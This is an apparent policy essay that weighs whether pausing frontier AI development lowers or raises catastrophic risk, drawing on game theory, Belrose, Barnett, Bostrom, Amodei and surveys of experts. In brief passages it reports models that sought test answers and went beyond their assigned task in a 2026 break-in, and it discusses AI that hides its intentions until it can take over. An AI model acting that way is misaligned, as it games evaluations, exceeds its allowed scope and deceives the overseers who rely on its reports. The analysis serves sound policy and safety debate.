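|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
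| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the original payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The revised payoffs turn it into a stag hunt. A country now does best to hold back if its rival does, but should still race if its rival races, so cooperation works as long as each side expects it from the other.

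The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because racing adds to the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several besides misalignment, including a preventive war started by the side that expects to lose. They also argue that racing undermines safety research. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them. And if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives.

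The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. That might require being many generations ahead, and rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing the model, training on its outputs or sabotaging the data centre. AI that improves itself might open the gap too quickly for rivals to respond, but they argue that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage. If they are right that the first to build AGI may not dominate, a pause is less likely to make the leader lose its position permanently, so q is smaller.

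The case for restraint depends on the third change, from 3 to 5 when both countries hold back, which represents the benefits of cooperation. With only the first two changes, a country whose rival held back would get 3 whether it raced or held back, and it would still do better by racing if the rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think agreements with verification and sanctions could secure the benefits of cooperation, but they don't estimate how likely countries are to reach such agreements.

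They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that holding back makes a race less likely, since racing gives the rival a reason to race too. They cite research that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. That was in 2025, before the signatories of the July 2026 letter described the pressure to keep up.

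Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that stopping alone could be better even against a rival that is sure to race. This could be so if extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, and if one country racing by itself is less dangerous than two racing each other. They leave this possibility out of their payoffs.

### What the extra time has to achieve

Every version of the case works only if r is well above zero. If the world waited until 2100 and learned nothing about alignment, it would face the same 50% risk 66 years later.

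For people with a very high p, a modest r isn't enough to make superintelligence safe to build. Removing a quarter of a 95% risk is a large gain, but it leaves a risk of 71%. To get down to 10%, the pause would have to remove about nine-tenths of the original risk. Yet MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could solve alignment now, because too few people can tell a real solution from a fatal one. It hopes a long halt would give the field time to mature. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

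Scher and colleagues doubt that having AI do the alignment research would work quickly. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be dangerous to build before somebody has solved it.

They would therefore end the halt only when certain conditions are met, which could include a years-long record of solved alignment problems and broad expert consensus that the methods work. This prevents governments from resuming on schedule with the problem unsolved. But the halt could last for decades, and the agreement to halt would have to survive that long. If it broke down after five years, the world would have five years of safety research and whatever compute overhang had built up by then.

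## The case that a pause makes matters worse

Some people oppose a pause because they think it would make AI more dangerous. AI researcher Nora Belrose gives one of the fullest versions of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for an online debate. She expects that a pause would make safety research worse, lead to a sudden jump in AI progress once it ended, and push work underground or to countries with looser rules.

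In the discussion that followed, she put p, the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment, at 1–2%. Much of her case depends on p being that low. At that level, the baseline pause does harm even if nobody overtakes the leader, because overhang adds more risk than the pause removes.

### Why Belrose thinks alignment is going well

Belrose compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see which neurons fire in a child's brain or adjust the connections between them. They can only reward, punish and set an example, and most children still turn out reasonably kind. But developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each number to improve the network's performance on any measure the developers choose, and gradient descent makes many small adjustments of this kind until performance stops improving.

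She concludes that training would almost surely weaken an AI's secret plan to kill people. Such a plan wouldn't help the AI earn better human ratings, and gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well.

The best reply is that gradient descent responds only to performance during training. An AI that shares its developers' aims and an AI that behaves well only until it can take over might get the same ratings, in which case training would not favour the first. Belrose agrees that everything depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and she thinks the record of language models suggests that it does.

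The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which models sought test answers, weakens this optimism. Training would reinforce such cheating if nobody noticed it, since it can raise a model's score. But the models had no plan to harm anyone, so the incident is poor evidence for a p of 50% or more.

### Safety research without new models

Safety researchers learn by watching a model misbehave, trying a correction and checking the result. Belrose argues that a pause would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

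She points to the years before GPT-3 (2020) as a kind of accidental pause. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. In her view this achieved very little and left the field with some misleading ideas. Progress came with capable language models, which developers learned to make helpful and less harmful by training them on human ratings, and later by having models criticise their own answers. These methods also made the models more useful, which she takes as a sign that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable.

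But researchers in a pause would be better off than those of 2019, because they would keep the models they already had. Belrose later said that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, only considerably worse research. The GPT-4 ceiling is also out of date, since a pause today would leave researchers with models that can break into companies, and they could study why. This partly supports Belrose's argument, because nobody could have studied that behaviour in GPT-4. How much researchers could still learn from existing models is covered in the section on how much a pause would lower misalignment risk.

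In the formula, this objection lowers r. If a pause achieves nothing for safety, r is zero and the baseline pause adds one percentage point of risk through overhang, whether p is 2% or 90%. The objection would therefore hold even for people who think catastrophe is likely. But worse research isn't enough to bring r to zero. A year of research at half the usual speed still adds half a year's progress before anyone builds more dangerous AI. For r to be zero or negative, the pause would have to do lasting damage. Belrose suggests this could happen if false theories became orthodoxy because researchers had no new evidence to refute them.

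### A jump when the pause ends

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a misalignment catastrophe comes from a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AIs suddenly become far more capable than everything before them. If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help align the next one and can correct their mistakes. After a sudden jump, the new AI may be too clever for anyone to correct.

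She expects progress to be gradual by default, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. A pause could make it less gradual. At the time, the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every two and a half years. If this continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, and developers could use all the extra computing power as soon as governments lifted the pause. Hardware would improve by only about a third in one year, so this part of the argument applies mainly to long pauses.

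Governments could lift the restrictions gradually to avoid a jump. Belrose replies that the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

She also assumed that a realistic pause would leave hardware unrestricted, as most proposals did in 2023. The most ambitious proposals, such as MIRI's draft treaty and the ten-year plan of October 2026, now restrict chips. Her assumption still fits a pause by a few companies, which have no power over chip factories.

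Her expectation of gradual progress is also less secure now that employees of the leading companies say AI research may soon be automated. If they are right, a fast takeoff could happen even without a pause, so avoiding a pause would not protect against one. The section on how much faster AI would advance after a pause tests both possibilities.

This objection succeeds on its own if the jump adds more risk than the pause removes. In the baseline case, a very small increase in risk is enough when p is 2%, but the increase must exceed 12.5 percentage points when p is 50%. Someone with a high p could still accept the objection if they thought a jump multiplies the danger. A jump that made the risk left after the baseline pause a third larger would cancel the benefit of the pause at every level of p.

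### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose doubts that every country with a chance of building powerful AI would join a pause, because each could gain so much by staying out or cheating. She therefore asks what would happen if only some Western countries paused:

- Illegal laboratories would open in those countries and train their models on computers abroad.
- The least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home.
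- Other governments would invest heavily while they had a chance to get ahead.
- Legal companies would look for loopholes, for example by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently.

As the other countries caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow. Governments might then lift it all at once, causing the jump she fears most. They might also be tempted to go to war to stop their rivals. She quotes Yudkowsky's view that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

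These effects raise q, the chance of losing the lead, and p′, the chance that the new leader causes a catastrophe. They also link q to h, because a pause that ends because of panic about rivals is likely to end abruptly.

Events have supported part of her argument. No global pause exists, and Chinese companies are strong enough to benefit from a Western one. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes JPMorgan's judgement that recent Chinese models came close to the American frontier. Her forecast about illegal laboratories and departing researchers remains untested, since no country has paused. An illegal laboratory would need thousands of advanced chips to match a leading company, and a government aware of the problem could restrict the use of foreign data centres.

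Even if the forecast is right, whether a pause does harm still depends on p. With the other values at their baseline, a 20% chance of losing the lead makes the pause harmful if p is 10%, but not if p is 50%.

### Pauses that nobody can end

The outcomes described so far come from a pause that ends badly. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) considers an indefinite pause in an essay from the same debate, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which Belrose recommends. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but thought an indefinite one would probably do net harm. In 2023 he saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

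Governments have extended temporary bans before. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Strict rules can have the same effect as a ban. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990.

He sees two reasons why an AI pause might go the same way. First, governments might require companies to prove that a new model is safe before they resume. He doubts that companies could do so within decades, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Second, computing power would build up during the pause, and people would know that ending it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They would therefore become more afraid to end the pause the longer it lasted.

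A legislature could respond by requiring low risk instead of proof of safety, or by writing an end date into the law, though the German case shows that an end date may not hold. But Barnett's own examples include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists adopted voluntarily and soon lifted. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until alignment is solved, however long that takes, so it doesn't object to a pause that could last decades.

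The break-even formula assumes that somebody eventually builds advanced AI, so the possibility of a permanent pause must be counted in the cost of delay, c. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that the pause never ends, and that a future without advanced AI is worth 0.5. With p at 20%, this possibility lowers expected value by about seven percentage points, more than the four points that the baseline pause gains. With p at 60%, it lowers expected value by less than one point, while the pause gains 14, because a future with advanced AI is then worth little more than a future without it. The risk that a pause becomes permanent should therefore worry mainly people who think p is low.

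### What enforcement could do to freedom

Barnett also worries about how governments would enforce a long pause. He points out that countries can't even stop tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on advanced AI could gain far more than a tax haven does. Breaking the ban would also get cheaper every year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, normal progress could bring the price back down within a decade.

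Better methods would reduce the cost further. Barnett thinks developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. A cap on computing power would then no longer be enough, and governments would have to stop researchers from finding and sharing better methods. The draft bans such research. Barnett considers this a ban on what people ordinarily regard as free speech, and thinks only a global police state could enforce it for more than a few decades. He says he would prefer even that to an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that one was.

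Belrose shares this fear. She opposes a pause by a few countries because she thinks it would fail. She also opposes a global pause, because she puts the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if governments actually enforced one.

Suppose a pause has a 35% chance of leading to tyranny, tyranny is as bad as extinction, and neither a rival's lead nor tyranny without a pause is possible. The baseline pause, which removes a quarter of the risk, then does harm unless p is above about 70%. A long halt that removed nine-tenths of the risk would do harm unless p was above about 38%. This argument is much stronger than the fear of a permanent pause, because it applies even to people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely. It still wouldn't persuade someone at MIRI who puts p at 95%.

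Readers of the two essays replied that states would abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule, and that the world had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. The 35% also overstates the harm of a pause if tyranny could arise without one. Scher and colleagues fear that a few people could control a superintelligence if nobody stops the race, so a fair comparison would count only the extra risk of tyranny that the pause creates.

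### Washington's case in 2026

Leading US officials also oppose a pause, mainly because of China. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said that people were warning of "things that won't happen". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that a day later he called the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world.

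House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", which he called a matter of national security. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) adds that he favours independent auditors and more transparency, and thinks companies can regulate themselves and slow down if they want to.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he says in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. At a House hearing in September, he said it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and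 safety in tech race with China*.

Trump's remarks imply a p close to zero. If p is that low, the baseline pause does harm whatever China does, and he doesn't need the argument about the race to oppose it. Johnson and Bessent seem to take the danger more seriously. Johnson wants safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away". Bessent has criticised AI alarmism but plans to propose a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

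Bessent's statements imply a high q and a v near zero, and with those values a pause can do harm even when p is high. If the pause has a 20% chance of losing the United States its lead and a Chinese-led future is worth nothing, the pause does harm unless p is above about 52%. Raising v to its baseline of 0.5 lowers that threshold to about 39%. If the chance of losing the lead is 50% and v is zero, the threshold rises to about 81%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely the United States is to lose its lead by pausing.

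Bessent's account of Chinese AI gives some reason to doubt that q is so high. He told the committee that Chinese developers distil American models and that the United States has a substantial lead in the chips that AI runs on. If so, Chinese progress would slow once there were no new American models to copy. Amodei's reply is different. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that democratic countries can slow down, but only within the limits of their lead over China. The section on how likely a pause is to hand over the lead covers how large that lead is and how quickly a pause would use it up.

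The officials also offer alternatives to a pause. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that companies frightened by their own models can slow down without anyone's permission, and he suspects them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. The July letter's signatories have already given the best answer, that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Bessent thinks the best guarantee of safety is to make developers liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Liability may well prevent smaller accidents, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not survive to enforce a judgment.

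"China won't pause" is also a prediction about what China would do if the United States stopped alone. China might act differently if both countries had to stop and could check on each other. Johnson rejects a transnational agency to regulate AI, and there is little enthusiasm in China either. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert quoted by Qi, says American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The two governments have since begun a dialogue on superintelligence that covers risk management, model testing and human oversight, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*. Bessent says the competition will continue alongside it.

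## The case for a late, short pause within the lead

Some people want the leader to continue until AI is close to dangerous, then pause for less time than a rival would need to catch up. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called this a "surgical pause" in the 2023 essay that gave the example of a 1.9999-year pause.

He contrasts this pause with the six-month halt that the open letter of March 2023 called for. He reports that most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare to train their next big models anyway, so an immediate halt would have achieved little. Researchers would learn more from a pause just before the dangerous point, because they would have more advanced models to experiment on. The leading company could also pause without a treaty or a law, although it could pause for longer if its rivals joined in.

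In the break-even formula, pausing late raises r, and resuming before a rival catches up keeps q close to zero. If q is exactly zero, the baseline pause helps at any p above 4%.

### Not knowing when to stop, or for how long

The plan depends on knowing when AI will become dangerous and how large the lead is, and Alexander concedes that nobody may know either. A leader that stops too early uses up its lead studying models that aren't dangerous yet, but if it waits too long, it may already have built the model it was worried about.

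Misjudging the lead can do just as much harm. Suppose a rival needs between 8 and 16 months to catch up, with every length in that range equally likely. A pause of just under 12 months would then lose the lead about half the time. If p is 20%, the baseline break-even probability is 8%, so the leader should resume after about eight and a half months. If p is 40%, the leader can wait about a month longer.

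Supporters of the surgical pause advise caution about both numbers, which means stopping early and resuming early. The leader could also watch its rival and resume once the rival gets close, instead of fixing the pause's length in advance. But the leader would need to know how good the rival's unreleased models are.

### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a short, late pause, but for a different reason. In his models, which include no rival, delay is harmful because people die while they wait.

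Bostrom takes what he calls the person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who are alive today. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later. He limits himself to one perspective because, he argues, the whole problem may be too complicated for a single paper. From this perspective, a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within some decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

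His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

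This holds for any p below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the assumed benefit of superintelligence is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk if waiting would improve the odds. He therefore uses his next model to work out when to launch. He assumes that each year safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage and the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying.

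If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of research removes two percentage points. Waiting that year loses almost as much, because 2.5% of people die during it and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them. The best delay is therefore only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research removes five points and waiting loses little more than one, so the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to about 19%.

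For other combinations, Bostrom calculates these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

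The wait is short when research reduces the risk very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays occur when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

Someone who cares less about the distant future gains less from a 1,400-year life, so they have less reason to hurry. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the 9.4-year delay grows to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical reluctance to gamble with their life raises it to 8.4 years, but they still launch at a risk of about 21%. The results are less stable when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the same 3% discount changes the result from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

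For a one-year pause with p at 20%, the deaths during the delay make c about 0.02, which lowers the baseline break-even probability from 8% to about 4%. But someone who counts only people now alive might also choose a higher v, since an aligned Chinese superintelligence could presumably cure ageing as well as an American one. With v at 1, the break-even probability rises to about 14%.

### Why Bostrom would pause after AGI exists

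Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will no longer be limited to studying its predecessors. They can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, and then by 25% over the next year. The total fall is about 30% after 3.6 months and about 48% after 16 months. If the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI, a 3.6-month pause at that stage removes only about 1.5% of it. With p at 20% and the other baseline values unchanged, the early pause does harm even if the lead is safe, while the late pause, after AGI arrives, is worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead is below about 10%.

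The best length for the pause depends on the initial risk and on how many years of safety research come before AGI. These are some of Bostrom's results if research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then:

| Years until AGI | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

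The same pause lengths recur because Bostrom assumes that research slows down at those points. These assumptions are guesses, since nobody has had an AGI to study. If the burst of progress lasted longer or never came, the best pause length would change.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could choose how soon AGI arrived. Suppose it would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. If the initial risk is 80%, hurrying has no benefit. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

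He uses "pause" to mean holding back full deployment and the largest increases in scale. Researchers could still raise the system's abilities slowly while testing it, so his pause may be closer to pacing than to a complete halt.

The developer could also use the tests to decide when to end the pause. In one version of the model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its AGI is, but tests it repeatedly and launches once the results are good enough. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results allow an earlier launch. Testing helps a developer that is unsure how dangerous its AGI is, but only if the developer is willing to keep waiting when the AGI fails.

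### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a real pause could be much worse than the ideal one in his models. He lists 14 ways it might backfire. Several match the fears of Belrose and Barnett, such as overhang, secret laboratories and a ban that never ends. Others are more about politics:

- If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
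- If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to warnings.
- An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where it would get less public scrutiny and might make a coup easier.
- Campaigns for a pause could draw attention to the strategic importance of AI and intensify the race.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, so the list is a reason to design any pause carefully, but it isn't enough to decide whether to have one.

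Bostrom thinks a leading developer that pauses alone would avoid many of these problems. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends naturally when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong enough, the competitor might agree to stop too.

But he puts the current lead at a few months. That might cover the first burst of safety progress, but not the full 1.3 years that is often best in his models. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

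### People who aren't born yet

The main objection to Bostrom's model is that it ignores future generations. If AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be born afterwards, and that loss could be far greater than the deaths caused by a delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its value each year, launching immediately is the best choice in his model, even though waiting a year would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who counts billions of future lives might think that reduction is worth a year's delay.

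Bostrom concedes much of this. He says that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider factors he left out. He had planned to analyse the question for future generations too, but the paper was already long. He also cites his 2003 work, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile from the impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely. Counting future generations therefore strengthens his case for pausing once AGI exists, but weakens his case for reaching AGI quickly and keeping the pause short.

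This doesn't mean people should wait forever. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thinks a world without AI has a greater than 50% chance of being dead or in serious decline within a century. Spread evenly, a 50% risk would be about 0.7% a year, which outweighs a gain of 0.2 points. But he expects those dangers to build up over generations, so a short pause now would add much less risk than that.

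Some people may also reject Bostrom's arithmetic for those already alive. He notes that his risk figure could represent the share of humanity that a launch kills, rather than the chance that it kills everyone. Then a launch certain to kill 97% of people would break even if the survivors went on to live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that bargain, which suggests that people care about more than expected years of life.

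### Amodei's version

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to start improving AI capabilities more slowly now, although he expects that progress "will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons are that AI systems increasingly help build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed AI agents can go far beyond their assigned task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful agents could spread through networks of hacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

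He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

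Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, an early slowdown would also have a substantial r. There would then be less reason to save the whole lead for a pause after AGI exists.

To keep China from overtaking the US during the slowdown, he wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect American models from theft and act against unauthorised distillation. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown without raising the risk of losing the lead.

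A pause of a year or two is enough only if alignment mostly requires applying known methods carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the size of the risk by how they train, inspect and safeguard their models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If thezvi is right, an extra year of careful work might do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

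### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project offers the US government four options:

- **A temporary halt.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, which would leave none for training new ones.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** Companies would use perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. They would have to publish the safety results and most of the code, so a company that disguised capability work as safety work would be giving it to its competitors.
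- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to help develop new models only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum.

The group would start with the halt, because it needs almost no preparation. It would then move to either fixed shares or older models, and eventually to the limit on risk. Fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer more time later, when AI is more dangerous but also more able to help with safety. A limit on risk could let companies move quickly at first and slow them down as the danger grew.

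But such a limit depends heavily on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The suggested limit of 1% a month is also far from safe. If three companies each ran that risk, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe within 17 months.

The group is confident that strong measures should begin around the time when a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that moment range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now. They warn that a government that plans to wait might change its mind, or might not recognise the moment until AI had become even more dangerous. Starting early would set a precedent and give officials practice.

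Like Alexander, the group would have the United States slow down only while it stays ahead. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and that the United States could speed up again if China came too close. It also doubts that moving fast always protects the lead. American companies can't yet keep a determined state from stealing their models, so China might acquire a powerful model soon after an American company builds it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead.

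### Preparing to slow down only if necessary

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would prepare for pacing without starting it. It would move resources away from automated AI research only if that work crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and it doesn't think the current level of automation justifies doing so.

IFP finds the evidence of a speed-up mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models improved faster than earlier ones, but Epoch AI's tests showed no general acceleration as of August 2026. Even if AI took over AI research entirely, IFP thinks progress might only continue at its current rate, for instance if companies ran short of useful data. Slowing down could then delay economic growth and new medicines for little benefit. IFP argues that nobody yet knows enough to take the decision lightly, but it doesn't claim that the costs exceed the benefits.

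IFP also worries that, without a plan, frightened politicians might respond to a serious incident by banning new data centres, which would hold back safety research and useful applications as well. It therefore recommends steps that are cheap or have other benefits even if the danger never appears. These include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, better ways to verify international agreements, and tighter controls on chips to extend the American lead.

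Waiting for evidence can make a pause much more valuable. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, a pause has a 5% chance of losing the lead, and everything else is at its baseline value. Pausing in both cases raises expected value by only half a percentage point, because the harm when p is 2% offsets most of the benefit when p is 30%. If a test could reliably distinguish the two cases, the leader could pause only when p was 30%, for an average gain of about two points. Even if the test missed half the dangerous cases, the gain would be about one point. These gains are possible only if the warning comes while there is still time to stop.

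### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, ties pausing to having a significant lead. This resembles the surgical pause, since a company without a lead can't delay dangerous AI for long by stopping alone. But if two companies were equally advanced, both might continue development, however dangerous they thought their models were. This could easily happen, since Bostrom finds it unclear which developer is currently ahead.

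The break-even formula supports a lead condition only when the company likely to take the lead would do worse than the current leader. Losing the lead to an equally careful American competitor could cost Anthropic a great deal of money without leaving the world much worse off. The harm could be much greater if the competitor was more reckless, or if the pause helped China overtake both companies. A company deciding whether to pause therefore needs to consider who is behind it as well as how far behind they are.

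## How much a pause would lower misalignment risk

A pause helps only if it removes some of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, however high that risk is. The benefit in the formula is r times p, and each needs its own evidence. Thousands of researchers have estimated p, but estimates of r are much scarcer and rest mostly on indirect evidence.

### Estimates of p

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that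 the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

For that round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Nobody knows whether the other 90% worry more or less than those who replied. The survey probably underrepresents frontier company staff, because their companies now publish less in these conferences and journals. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026.

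The spread of answers matters more than the median. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. With the other values at baseline, a pause does harm at 1% even if there is no chance of losing the lead, but at 25% it helps unless that chance exceeds 11%. The break-even chance of losing the lead is 3% using the median estimate and about 7% using the mean. The mean is the right choice if every researcher's estimate gets equal weight, because each extra point of p adds the same amount to the gain from a pause.

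Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Geoffrey Hinton is at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Dario Amodei at 10–25%, Paul Christiano at 46% and Dan Hendrycks at over 80%. The list is second-hand, and some of the numbers may be out of date. In September 2026 Christiano, an alignment researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

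### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates differ partly because people disagree about how hard alignment is, and partly because they are estimating different things. Some estimate the chance of extinction, and others include any permanent loss of human control. Estimates for much milder events can be similar. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. They counted any event that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, and humanity could recover from such an event.

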